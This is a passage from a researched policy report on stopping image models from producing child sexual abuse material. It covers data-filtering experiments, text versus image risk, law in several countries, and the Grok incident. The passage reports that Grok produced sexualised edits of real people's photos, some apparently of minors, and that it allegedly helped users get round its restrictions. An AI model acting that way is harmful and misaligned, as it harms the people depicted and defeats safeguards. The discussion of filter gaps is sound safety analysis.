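Creţu and colleagues plot the results for the unfiltered models but do not state the number of attempts. They describe the extra effort after filtering as "only a few more queries". Any model needs at least one attempt, so filtering cannot have multiplied the number of attempts by more than 12 for CC3M or nine for LAION-Face. Filtering clearly affected the pictures, lowering raters' confidence that they showed a child wearing glasses by 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for CC3M and 2.1 points for LAION-Face.

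Creţu's team also suggests a test for whether a defence is good enough. A developer would choose a very long period, such as 20 years, and check whether a person using a given method would need longer than that to succeed. At five seconds per picture, 20 years allows about 126 million attempts, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 42 million. About one in four attempts on the filtered models succeeded. A company with a closed model can add other safeguards, although offenders can open several accounts. The team tested filtering only on its own.

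The study's main weakness is that it uses children wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM. Its pictures show faces, mostly of clothed people, and the researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex. The real combination might be harder for a model to generate, in which case filtering would protect better than it did in the study, but the researchers could not lawfully test this.

### How complete would a filter have to be?

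The filter caught about 94% of the pictures of children in CC3M and 87% of those in LAION-Face. The number of pictures it missed may be a better measure than these percentages, because a model learns from the pictures that remain. After filtering, about 0.6% of CC3M, or nearly 10,000 pictures, still showed children.

Verma and colleagues' threshold of 200 to 600 training images for a face or art style gives a rough idea of how few images of children might be enough. If the 600 figure also applied to children as a category, a filter would have to catch 99.6% of the children in CC3M and 99.985% of those in LAION-Face to keep the number below 600. The true threshold could be quite different, and the hair-and-glasses tests suggest it may be much lower.

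Filtering is less effective on larger datasets. At a fixed detection rate, a dataset with ten times as many pictures will contain ten times as many missed children, and the best detector Creţu and colleagues studied would leave millions of them in a dataset of billions. They also expect models trained on more data to be better at combining what they have learned. They therefore regard their CC3M results as an upper limit on how much harder filtering would make it for a commercial model to produce the combination.

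Kale and colleagues list the effect of partial cleaning as an open problem and ask whether removing even 99.9% of the unwanted images would be enough. In LAION-Face, a filter that caught 99.9% of the children would still have missed about 4,000. Creţu and colleagues suggest that children in the distant background may contribute little to a model's ability to draw a child, so a filter may not need to catch them. Establishing which pictures matter most could help, but nobody has done so yet.

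### Older faces

Filtering had a larger effect on age than on the number of attempts. The children in the successful pictures looked between seven and eight years old on average without filtering, and about 15 with it. The averages include only pictures that raters thought showed someone under 18, so 15 is near the maximum.

The study does not establish why this happened. The filter may have missed teenagers more often than small children, or the models may have made young adults look slightly younger. Either would be consistent with a model that had nearly lost the concept of a young child but kept some concept of people close to adulthood.

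A filtered model that tends to draw 15-year-olds would be less useful to people who make AI-generated CSAM, because most of the material the IWF finds depicts younger children. Creţu's team argues that filtering should aim to make models unattractive to offenders, since preventing every possible illegal image may be unachievable. By that standard, the filter did better than the count of attempts suggests. But a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM, and some offenders seek images of children that age.

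### If the filter were perfect

The team simulated a perfect filter by using a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained, so no picture in the training data could have shown it. They never got the unaltered model to draw the character, either by name or with any of 20 descriptions. Perfect filtering may therefore work for a closed model that users can't alter.

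An age group is much harder to leave out of the training data than a cartoon character, though. Many 17-year-olds look like 19-year-olds, so a model trained on pictures of young adults also learns much of what older teenagers look like.

For open-weight models, the researchers concluded that even perfect filtering gives no protection, because people can teach a model a removed concept again.

Thorn recommends separation only for open models, but filtering gave some protection only to closed ones. However, Thorn also expects separation to reduce the risk that a model accidentally produces abuse imagery in response to an innocent request. That benefit doesn't depend on stopping determined offenders, and Creţu's results don't contradict it because her team tested only deliberate attempts.

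### Mothers and playgrounds

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the other things in those pictures. To test whether this affected the models, Creţu and colleagues used them to generate 50 pictures each of a woman, a mother and a playground.

The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at drawing playgrounds, while the CC3M model showed no clear decline. This is probably because LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children, so the filter would have removed nearly all its playgrounds. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, which probably left enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

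Raters judged the mothers in the filtered CC3M model's pictures to be 12.5 years older on average than before filtering, and those in the filtered LAION-Face model's pictures to be nearly nine years older. A young mother is more likely to appear with a small child, so the filter probably deleted more pictures of young mothers than of older ones. The models did not become worse at drawing mothers. With CC3M, raters were more confident that the pictures showed an adult woman, perhaps because fewer of the remaining training pictures of mothers had children in them. The filtered LAION-Face model was more likely to draw women and mothers in the style of a painting than as a photograph.

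To test whether the filter's many false alarms caused these effects, the researchers repeated the experiment with filters that made fewer of them. With LAION-Face, mothers were no longer significantly older and women no longer looked more like paintings. But the CC3M model now drew fewer playgrounds and more painted mothers than the unfiltered one. Removing images of children seems to have some side effects however accurate the filter is.

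A standard test of image quality, which compares a large batch of generated pictures with real ones, missed most of this. It showed no significant change in six of eight comparisons, so a company relying on it might conclude that filtering had not harmed the model. Larger datasets would probably bring back the playgrounds, since more pictures of them would survive the filter. The age of mothers is harder to correct, because the filter would remove young mothers more often than older ones at any dataset size.

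### Removing adult content instead

The other choice is to keep images of children and remove adult sexual content. This probably removes less data, since LAION's classifier tagged only about 3% of LAION-5B, while the filter for children removed more than a quarter of each dataset. It is also easier for companies that already refuse to produce adult content, since their customers still want pictures of children, such as at birthday parties or in school uniforms. Kale and colleagues describe it as one of the current approaches to preventing the combination.

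Stable Diffusion 2 is the best-known example of a model trained on data filtered to remove adult content. LAION's classifier had scored each picture for how likely it was to be unsafe, and the model's developers left out those with high scores. Creţu and colleagues cite two later studies in which the models could still generate sexually explicit content. This is compatible with O'Brien and Hadero's finding that harmful content had become harder to produce, because a filter can make an output rarer without eliminating it. The filter also removed only pictures that the classifier scored highly, so milder sexual pictures and any explicit ones it underrated would have stayed in the data.

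Less evidence is available for newer models. If a company keeps its promise to separate images of children from adult sexual content, it should not train any general-purpose model on both. But Kale and colleagues point out that developers usually describe their safety measures only in general terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strictly a company filtered its data or what it treated as sexual.

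"Sexually explicit" is difficult to define for a filter. A person's age is a single fact, even if a picture doesn't always reveal it, but whether a picture is sexual can depend on its purpose and setting as well as on what it shows. A filter has to classify life drawings, pictures of breastfeeding, underwear advertisements and anatomy textbook illustrations, and reasonable people would disagree about which of these count as explicit.

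Thorn defines adult sexual content as material that is "pornographic" or mainly depicts explicit sexual acts, but adds that the meaning of pornographic is "highly context-dependent". It warns that a filter that ignores context could worsen discrimination against marginalised groups. The definition also affects safety, because one that covered only sexual acts would leave nudity in the data. Broadening it would catch more but would also delete medical and artistic pictures, much as the filter for children deleted pictures of playgrounds.

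Some pictures involve both concepts without being abusive. Kale and colleagues give the example of children's medical imagery, which may show a child's body for a legitimate reason. A filter for adult pornography might not catch such a picture, and a model could learn something from it that the developer meant to exclude.

Creţu's team chose to filter children partly because the concept is narrower and less ambiguous, so its figures can't be used to judge the removal of adult content. Filtering adult content would probably have the same general problems, since no classifier finds every sexual picture either. It is less clear which filter would work better. Partial removal of adult content might make the output less explicit, just as partial removal of children made the faces older, but the team didn't test this.

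Kale and colleagues would prefer a model that can learn both concepts but can't combine them. They mention research on keeping sensitive training data in a separate store that a developer can later disconnect from the model. This design might lower the quality of the harmless pictures the model generates, and it would still need software that reliably identifies which training pictures belong in the store.

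## Why might allowing adult content be riskier for image models than for text models?

Allowing adult content probably increases the risk of CSAM more for an image model than for a text model, because a picture can show a real child or pass for a record of abuse, and software has to estimate the ages of the people in it from their appearance. The composition problem doesn't explain the difference, since language models combine concepts at least as easily as image models do. The size of the risk also depends on what a company means by allowing adult content.

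### Three ways to allow adult content

If a developer leaves adult sexual images in the training data, the model learns to depict such content. The provider can block all sexual output, but the model keeps the ability, and anyone who gets past the block can use it.

The provider of a closed-weight model may not need to alter the weights to let adults request sexual images, because it can simply change its policy. But filtering the output then becomes harder. A filter that enforces a ban only has to detect that an image is sexual, while one that allows adult content must also assess whether everyone in the image looks like an adult.

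Finally, if a developer publishes the weights of a model that can make adult content, users can remove any filter, so the developer's policy has little practical effect.

### The argument for images

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave an early version of the argument in November 2022, when his company released Stable Diffusion 2.0 without most of the adult images in its training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as writing, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW stands for "not safe for work" and usually means nudity or sex.) A developer therefore had to remove one or the other. A fuller version has five premises:

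1. The model can depict adult sexual content.
2. The model can depict children.
3. The model can combine the two.
4. The resulting picture is itself illegal and may show a real child.
5. The check that should stop the picture must judge age by eye.

If all five are true, a model allowed to make adult content is more likely to produce CSAM, and the CSAM is more likely to reach a user.

Developers have the most control over whether a model can depict adult sexual content. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a paper on how companies' choices affect misuse, compares three generations of Stable Diffusion and finds that people used the filtered second generation much less for sexual content. The filter may not be the only reason. Fortune (2022) reported that the same release made it harder to depict celebrities or imitate particular artists, so users had other reasons to avoid it. People who wanted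 sexual images could also keep using version 1.5, so they may not have made fewer overall.

Most general-purpose image generators can depict children because customers want them to. A developer could train a separate model for adult content and filter children out of its training data, but the filtering experiments suggest that the model would still learn something about children from the pictures the filter missed.

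Experiments with harmless stand-in concepts make it likely that models can combine the two, although nobody can lawfully measure how often they would.

Most such pictures are illegal, but for different reasons. A sexual picture that uses an identifiable child's face is illegal in the United States even if the child was never abused. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the law is less settled when the child is wholly invented. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a British survey in which 40% of adults either thought AI-generated CSAM was legal or did not know.

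### Why permission makes age matter

A service has to judge the age of the person in a sexual image only if it permits adult content, because a service that bans all sexual images blocks the image whatever the person's age.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter fails to recognise 1% of sexual pictures as sexual. Under a ban, 1% of the illegal pictures the model makes would get through. Suppose instead that the provider permits adult images and adds an age check that wrongly passes 5% of people who look under 18. The service then stops an illegal picture only if both checks work. If their errors are independent, the share that gets through is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or 5.95%, nearly six times the share under a ban. Permitting adult images would probably also attract more requests for sexual images, which would further increase the number of illegal pictures that get through.

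The real error rates could be higher or lower than these, and they are likely to be highest for people who look close to 18. But the age check can never make the combined system stricter than the ban it replaces.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a ban on sexual films of children would prevent serious artistic work. It thought this unlikely, partly because a director could cast an adult who looked younger. The actor's date of birth would prove that they were an adult. A generated person has no date of birth, so a filter or a court can judge age only by appearance.

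Canadian law considers both a person's actual age and the age they appear to be in a picture. Under the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), someone accused of making an illegal picture can argue that they believed the person was an adult only if they took all reasonable steps to find out the person's age and to ensure that the picture did not depict an adult as someone under 18. A generated person has no actual age, so only the second duty is meaningful for generated pictures.

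### The same argument for text

A general-purpose language model learns about sex and about children from novels, news reports, medical advice and other text. It can combine the two at least as readily as an image model can, because a story doesn't need consistent anatomy or lighting, and changing one number can change a character's age. The first three premises are therefore at least as true of text as of images, and on their own they would imply that adult content is just as risky in a language model.

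Age is usually easier to judge in text than in images. A story often states a character's age or mentions a job or school year that indicates it. A filter can look for these details, and a human reviewer can point to the sentence that establishes the age. The filter must still interpret what it reads, because some stories leave age vague and others give an adult's age to a character they otherwise describe as a child. But a stated age is at least part of the story, whereas in an image request it is only an instruction, and a model asked for a 25-year-old woman may draw someone who looks 15.

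The other large difference is how the output can harm a real child. A sexual story about a named child may be cruel and frightening, but it can't be mistaken for a photograph, as a generated image can. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which one in 17 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. They also cite research on sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more. In one American study, 13% of victims said the offender had used AI to make the material. In an Australian survey of young people, 41% of victims said the offender had digitally manipulated it, which could include ordinary photo editing.

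Much of this material comes from "nudify" tools, which edit a photograph that the user supplies. Creating adult images only from written descriptions poses less of this danger, so a provider could permit that and forbid users from sexualising uploaded photographs. However, a description can still name a famous child.

Pictures can also mislead the police in ways that stories cannot. According to Kale and colleagues, offenders partly edit real abuse images, which makes it hard to tell whether a picture shows a child in current danger, shows a survivor who is already safe, or is fabricated. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that the editing may remove details that could help investigators find the child.

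Ó Ciardha and colleagues list seven kinds of harm from AI-generated CSAM, and four depend mainly on its being visual:

- the use of real children's likenesses
- extortion and grooming with fabricated images
- teenagers' sexual images of classmates
- the obstruction of police work

The remaining three are that the material may make abuse seem normal, lead some people to offend and create a market. Written material could plausibly do all three. But the evidence that either text or images lead people to offend is fairly weak, while the harms that depend on pictures are much better documented. This supports treating images as the greater danger without assuming that text is harmless.

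### Words and pictures in law

US federal law distinguishes sharply between words and pictures, for reasons that go back to *Ferber*. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual pictures of children even if the pictures were not obscene. It reasoned that making them abuses a child, that their circulation prolongs the harm, and that selling them encourages people to make more. It limited the new category to works that "visually depict" children. Written descriptions kept their constitutional protection unless they were obscene, because producing them does not require abusing a child.

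A picture can also be drawn without abusing a child, and the Court followed that reasoning in 2002 when it struck down a law against pictures that merely appeared to show a minor. The law had covered material that involved no real child and was not obscene. Congress passed a narrower law the following year. The U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* covers drawings, cartoons, sculptures and computer-generated images, but not text, and applies even if the child does not exist. The picture must be obscene or, if it shows certain graphic acts, lack serious value.

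Obscene text is still a federal crime under older laws. A work is obscene if it meets all three parts of a test that the Supreme Court set in 1973:

- An average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex.
- It presents sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

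The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Arthur* (2022) is an example. Thomas Arthur ran a website with more than 25,000 sexual stories, many of them about the abuse of children, and charged for full access. A jury convicted him over stories and three drawings that authors had used as profile pictures. On appeal, both sides agreed that none of this met the federal definition of child pornography, so the judges assessed the stories and drawings for obscenity. They upheld every conviction over the stories but reversed one over a simple pencil drawing, which they did not find patently offensive. The maximum sentence was five years for each count involving text and 20 years for each count involving a drawing.

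Some judges have worried that a ban on obscene text could extend to literature. Stanford CIS (2009), a law-school centre on internet policy, describes a case in which another federal appeals court upheld a man's convictions for obscene emails that contained only text. A dissenting judge wondered if Vladimir Nabokov could have been convicted for emailing passages from *Lolita*. The Fifth Circuit judges distinguished Arthur's stories from *Lolita* because the stories had almost no plot and described little except sexual violence. That distinction is reasonable, but it requires a court to judge literary value, which is unnecessary when a photograph shows the abuse of a real child.

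Canadian law distinguishes much less between words and pictures. It treats writing as child sexual abuse and exploitation material if it encourages a sexual offence against someone under 18, or if its dominant characteristic is the description of such an offence for a sexual purpose. The penalties are the same as for pictures, with a maximum of 14 years for making the material and 10 for possessing it. The definition is still a little narrower for text, because the activity described must be a crime. It would cover an explicit picture of two older teenagers in a lawful relationship, but not a story about that relationship. Canada also allows a defence for work that has a legitimate artistic, educational, scientific or medical purpose and poses no undue risk to children.

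International law lets countries treat written material differently from images. The treaty reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) has a definition of abuse material that must include pictures and "may include written or audio content". A country may limit its offences to visual depictions, or to material about existing people, which could exclude wholly invented children.

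| | Written material | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Illegal to transport or sell if obscene | Illegal if a real or identifiable child appears; the definition also covers images that look real, and separate rules cover drawings |
| Canadian law | Illegal if it encourages a sexual offence against a minor or mainly describes one for a sexual purpose | Illegal if it shows explicit sexual activity by someone who is, or appears as, under 18 |
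| UN cybercrime treaty | Countries may include it | Countries must include it but may require an existing person |

An American company might therefore regard a sexual story about a child as a less serious legal problem than a picture, but it could not assume the same for its Canadian users. The case for treating images differently is stronger if it rests on likeness, evidence and the difficulty of judging age, because these do not vary by country.

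### Objections

Text models can harm children in ways the comparison so far leaves out. Kale and colleagues, whose paper is about images, mention text that sexualises minors and chatbots that used celebrities' voices for sexual conversations with children's accounts. They also suggest that software that can build relationships could help people extort children, although criminals do not yet seem to use it that way. A companion chatbot that treats a child as a sexual partner could do more damage than many pictures.

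This is a good reason not to call text safe, but it concerns a different risk. The most urgent matter with a chatbot is the user's age. A provider that permits sexual chat needs a way to keep children out, and may be able to check ages through accounts or identity documents. Those checks would not show an image provider whether the people in generated pictures look like adults, which is the more urgent matter for image models. No study has compared the total harm to children from the two kinds of model, so the argument supports a conclusion only about CSAM.

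Providers of closed models can inspect every picture before delivering it, which is an advantage over open release. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* points out that closed models can be severely misused if their controls are weak. An accurate filter is also hard to build. Kale and colleagues explain that most organisations may not hold the CSAM they would need to train one, and that those with access have no public benchmark for testing their systems. A provider that checks every picture may therefore not know how many illegal ones it misses.

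The objection about lawful expression is harder to answer. Adults have good reasons to make sexual images, including art, education and private pleasure. When Stability AI filtered its training data in 2022, some users accused it of censorship. Artnet News quotes one who asked, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" Mostaque replied that the filter was meant to protect children, but it affected everyone who used the model.

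The First Amendment restrains governments, so a company's refusal to generate adult content is not censorship in the constitutional sense. Still, adults lose something of value if most large providers refuse. The comparison with text suggests less restrictive options. A provider could permit written erotica about adults but refuse sexual pictures, or permit sexual pictures only of people who are unmistakably adults. The second option would exclude some lawful pictures of young-looking adults, but it would restrict expression much less than a complete refusal.

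### What follows for each kind of release

The case against allowing adult content is strongest for open-weight image models. It holds for them however accurately age can be judged, because nobody has to run an age check after release. Kale and colleagues write that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models adapted to make it, currently come from open-source models. This supports Thorn's advice to keep adult sexual content and pictures of children apart when training open models. Later training can undo this separation, so it will deter casual misuse more than organised offending, but few other safeguards still work once a model has been downloaded.

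For closed image services, the argument supports allowing adult images under certain conditions rather than banning them. A provider that allows them has to check that the people depicted are adults, which it didn't need to do when it refused all sexual images. It should be able to show how often that check fails, especially for people who look close to 18. It should also keep a complete ban on sexualising uploaded photographs until it can reliably establish who is in them and that they consented. If the provider can't measure how often the age check fails, refusing sexual images is the safer policy.

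A closed model that was trained on adult images but is not allowed to produce them poses a smaller risk than one that is, because a ban on adult images keeps the filter's task simple. The training data still determines how bad the output could be if the filter fails. A provider that never intends to permit adult images gains little from training on explicit ones, and leaving them out gives it a second safeguard.

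For text, the argument justifies refusing sexual content about minors and checking the ages of characters and users, but not refusing all sexual writing about adults, even in Canada, where the law on written material is strict. Publishing a language model's weights removes the provider's checks, as it does for an image model, and the stories people then write with it may be illegal. But a text-only model cannot put a real child's face into a scene of abuse.

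## What happened when services allowed adult images?

From August 2025, xAI let users of its chatbot, Grok, make sexual images of adults. Around the new year, Grok posted an estimated two to three million sexualised pictures on the social network X in less than two weeks, and thousands of them appeared to show children. Most of the pictures seem to have been edits of real photographs, so the case is weaker evidence of the composition problem than it first appears. OpenAI planned to allow erotica for adults in ChatGPT but shelved the plan in March 2026 before releasing anything.

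### What Grok allowed

Elon Musk owned xAI and X. The two main ways to use Grok were to address its account on X, which replied in public, and to use Grok's own website and app, where results stayed private unless the user shared them. SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that xAI began allowing adult content in August 2025, when it introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that permitted full nudity. In December, xAI opened image generation and editing to all users, according to a lawsuit described in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026).

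People on X were already asking Grok to undress people in other users' photographs. The requests multiplied on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for the New York Times that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

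In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 50,000 messages to the Grok account. About 95% were replies to posts, and nearly all of those were to someone else's post. The messages included questions as well as requests for pictures, so the figures don't show exactly how many pictures were edits of strangers' photographs. Bouchaud also found cases in which teenagers posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, other users then asked for sexualised versions, and Grok produced them.

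### How many of the images showed children

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output on X was sexual, and all three used software to sort the images. The Times took 525,000 images from the first week of January. One AI model picked out the images of women, another judged which of those images were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. The Times did not estimate the number of children shown.

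The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 posts from the 4,621,335 posts with images that Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaling the 101 up to all the posts gives an estimate of 23,338 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which most news reports round to 23,000.

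Bouchaud used a Google model to judge the clothing and apparent age of people in another 20,000 images. About 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, though not necessarily undressed. Bouchaud then reviewed those images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing.

| | Images examined | Share sexualised | Images appearing to show sexualised minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | At least 41% (women only), or 1.8 million in nine days | No estimate |
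| CCDH | 20,000 at random, posted 29 December–8 January | 65%, or 3 million in 11 days | 101 in the sample, or about 23,000 in total |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, posted 25 December–1 January | 53% in minimal clothing | 30 in the sample, with no estimate of a total |

CCDH's total is a rough estimate. The sample contained only 101 cases, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting mistakes about age. CCDH also counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so some of the pictures may have been legal. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued as Grok AI Allegedly Generated Over 20,000 Sexualised* notes that the study did not establish which images were illegal. Some people still treat the estimate as a count of CSAM. Vergnolle (2026), for example, writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images.

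CCDH's rate is about one image in 200, and Bouchaud's is about one in 670. The results may not conflict, because Bouchaud's sample ended just as the surge began and the two studies defined their categories differently.

The firmest evidence of illegal material came from the dark web, where the IWF said on 8 January that it had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that Grok had allegedly generated. The IWF had found nothing so clearly illegal from the chatbot on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). The large estimates therefore mostly cover milder images, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the worst ones Grok made in private.

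### What xAI changed

X first responded, on 8 or 9 January, by letting only paying users generate images through Grok's account. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. It complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability."

About a week later, X announced that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. By then, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from around half to below 10%. This rapid fall suggests that xAI could have added effective safeguards before it opened the tool to everyone.

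The new limits did not extend to Grok's website or app. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations from the standalone service and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported some images of people who might be minors to French regulators and a French hotline. In February, Reuters found that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when told they had not consented, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

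The company went further in the UK that autumn. It stopped users there from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content on the standalone service, and barred its companion chatbots from sexually explicit conversation, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

xAI has consistently put the responsibility on users. Its terms of service make them responsible for what they generate, and in July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of making CSAM with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, calls this the first such case and points out that xAI was itself facing lawsuits that argued the opposite. X's safety team says that people who tried to make this material with Grok's image tool deliberately broke the rules.

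People who ask for illegal images are responsible for doing so, but that is a poor explanation of what happened on X, where AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough. Virginia's investigators also allege that Grok's image filters worked inconsistently and that the chatbot sometimes helped users get round its restrictions.

### Editing a photograph is a different route

A model that edits a photograph of a child has to change part of the picture convincingly and keep the rest. Because the photograph already shows the child, the model needs to know much less about what children look like than one that starts from a written description. Filtering children out of the training data would therefore probably do little to prevent this kind of abuse.

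Filtering out adult sexual content might help more, since a model that has never learned nudity should be worse at adding it. But many of the pictures on X showed people in swimwear or underwear, which a model can learn from clothing advertisements. Making those pictures doesn't require a model to combine what it learned from adult sexual content with what it learned from images of children, as in the composition problem.

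Pictures that Grok made from written descriptions alone would be better evidence. Some of the images AI Forensics and the IWF found may be of this kind, but the published accounts do not describe how users made them. Outsiders also don't know what xAI trained Grok on. Vergnolle mentions, without endorsing, accusations that the training data included CSAM. If they are true, Grok could have learned from abuse images directly.

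The case is also an imperfect test of whether allowing adult content causes abuse. Spicy Mode arrived in August, but the surge on X came in late December, after xAI had opened image editing to everyone. This suggests that free, public and easy editing contributed more to the surge than the adult-content policy did. However, the website's output was private, so allowing adult content could have led to much uncounted abuse there.

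The case strongly supports a ban on sexualising uploaded photographs. Virginia's investigators say Grok never prompted users to say whether an uploaded photograph showed a real person or whether that person had agreed to the edit.

### OpenAI's shelved plan

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, OpenAI planned to release the feature in the first quarter of 2026, and Altman said it would not make ChatGPT a pornography generator.

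The plan seems to have been mainly about text. Altman spoke of erotica, which could include pictures. But when OpenAI put the plan on hold, it said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported on 26 March that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely.

The Grok case contributed to that decision even though it concerned pictures. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that Grok's output had alarmed OpenAI's investors and that OpenAI's staff had safety concerns. OpenAI was also worried about children reaching the erotica, because ChatGPT's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time. Axios does not say how many of those errors mistook a child for an adult, but ChatGPT has so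 many users that even a small share would mean a great many children.

OpenAI abandoned a plan that seems to have relied on checking the ages of users but not of the people in pictures. Because it released nothing, its experience is no evidence of how well a more cautious service would have worked.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and authorities in France, California and elsewhere opened investigations. The two regulators with the broadest powers over X in Europe have been slow to reach a conclusion.

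Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January and said three days later that it would continue despite X's new measures (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, lists the case as open and reports no finding on whether X broke the law. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It set aside the duties to protect children from pornography after X corrected a fault that had let some unverified accounts see age-restricted material.

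The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had not reached a decision by early December. The act requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports, and had rated the spread of CSAM a low risk in one of them.

Both regulators also have a gap in their powers. Ofcom says it cannot investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of the way the UK's Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. AI Forensics says the Digital Services Act covers X but, as of January, did not cover Grok's website and apps. The laws therefore applied to the public account but not to the private service, where users could make far more explicit pictures.

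On 23 November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. They argue that the companies misled people about what Grok would block. Virginia also wants the companies to give up any money they made from the practices. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," its attorney general wrote in the complaint. SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent and that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

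Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has brought her own case over sexualised images of her that she says users made with Grok. The company denies liability and argues that obviously fictitious material can't violate anyone's privacy.

### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain systems that make sexual images. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the act did not include this ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU's member states and the European Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, two months after the surge on X.

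European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans the supply and use of two kinds of AI system:

- Systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent.
- Systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, as an EU directive of 2011 defines it. The regulation's preamble makes clear that this includes wholly synthetic material. There is an exception for people with a lawful reason under national law, such as police investigators.

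A company that supplies a system breaks these bans only if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. That outcome must also be achievable without significant technical changes to the system. Anyone covered by the ban on use breaks it only by setting out to make the material.

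A service may still offer sexual images of invented adults, and of real adults if it has their explicit consent.

The ban on intimate images would probably not have covered much of what Grok posted in January. It excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are not visible, such as most pictures of people in bikinis. AI Forensics argued in January that such pictures also do harm and that laws limited to explicit content do not cover them. Whether pictures of children would have been covered depends on the directive's definition of abuse material.

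The ban covers the private service that the platform laws missed, because it applies to AI systems wherever people use them, whether or not they share the result. According to Cuatrecasas, the EU's AI Office alone will supervise systems whose maker also built the underlying model and systems built into very large platforms. Grok appears to fit both categories.

The regulation does not prohibit a model from being able to combine adult sexual content with images of children. Its preamble says that companies may continue developing this capability and lists data cleaning as one of several possible safeguards, along with refusals, output filters and abuse detection. Given the results of Creţu and colleagues' filtering experiments, a company that relied on data cleaning alone would probably struggle to show that it reliably prevents the outcome.

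The ban's effect on open-weight models is much less clear. If a user trains a downloaded model further to make abuse images, the original developer could argue that this was a significant technical modification. The preamble also says that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. Publishing a model adapted for making CSAM would seem to break the ban, since that is the model's purpose. But the new provisions contain no separate rule for websites that host other people's models.

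The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices date from February 2025 and do not cover the new bans, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. She has a point about the public account, but enforcing that act would not have affected the standalone service.

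## How does software judge whether a depicted person looks under 18?

Software either estimates a person's age from their face or body, or uses a model that can interpret pictures to judge whether a child is present. An error of two or three years makes little difference for a small child, but it can cause the software to classify a 17-year-old as an adult. When Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 child detectors, the best found 92 to 94% of the pictures that showed a child, but also flagged 13 to 35% of the pictures that did not.

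### Estimating an age from a face

A face-based estimator works in four steps:

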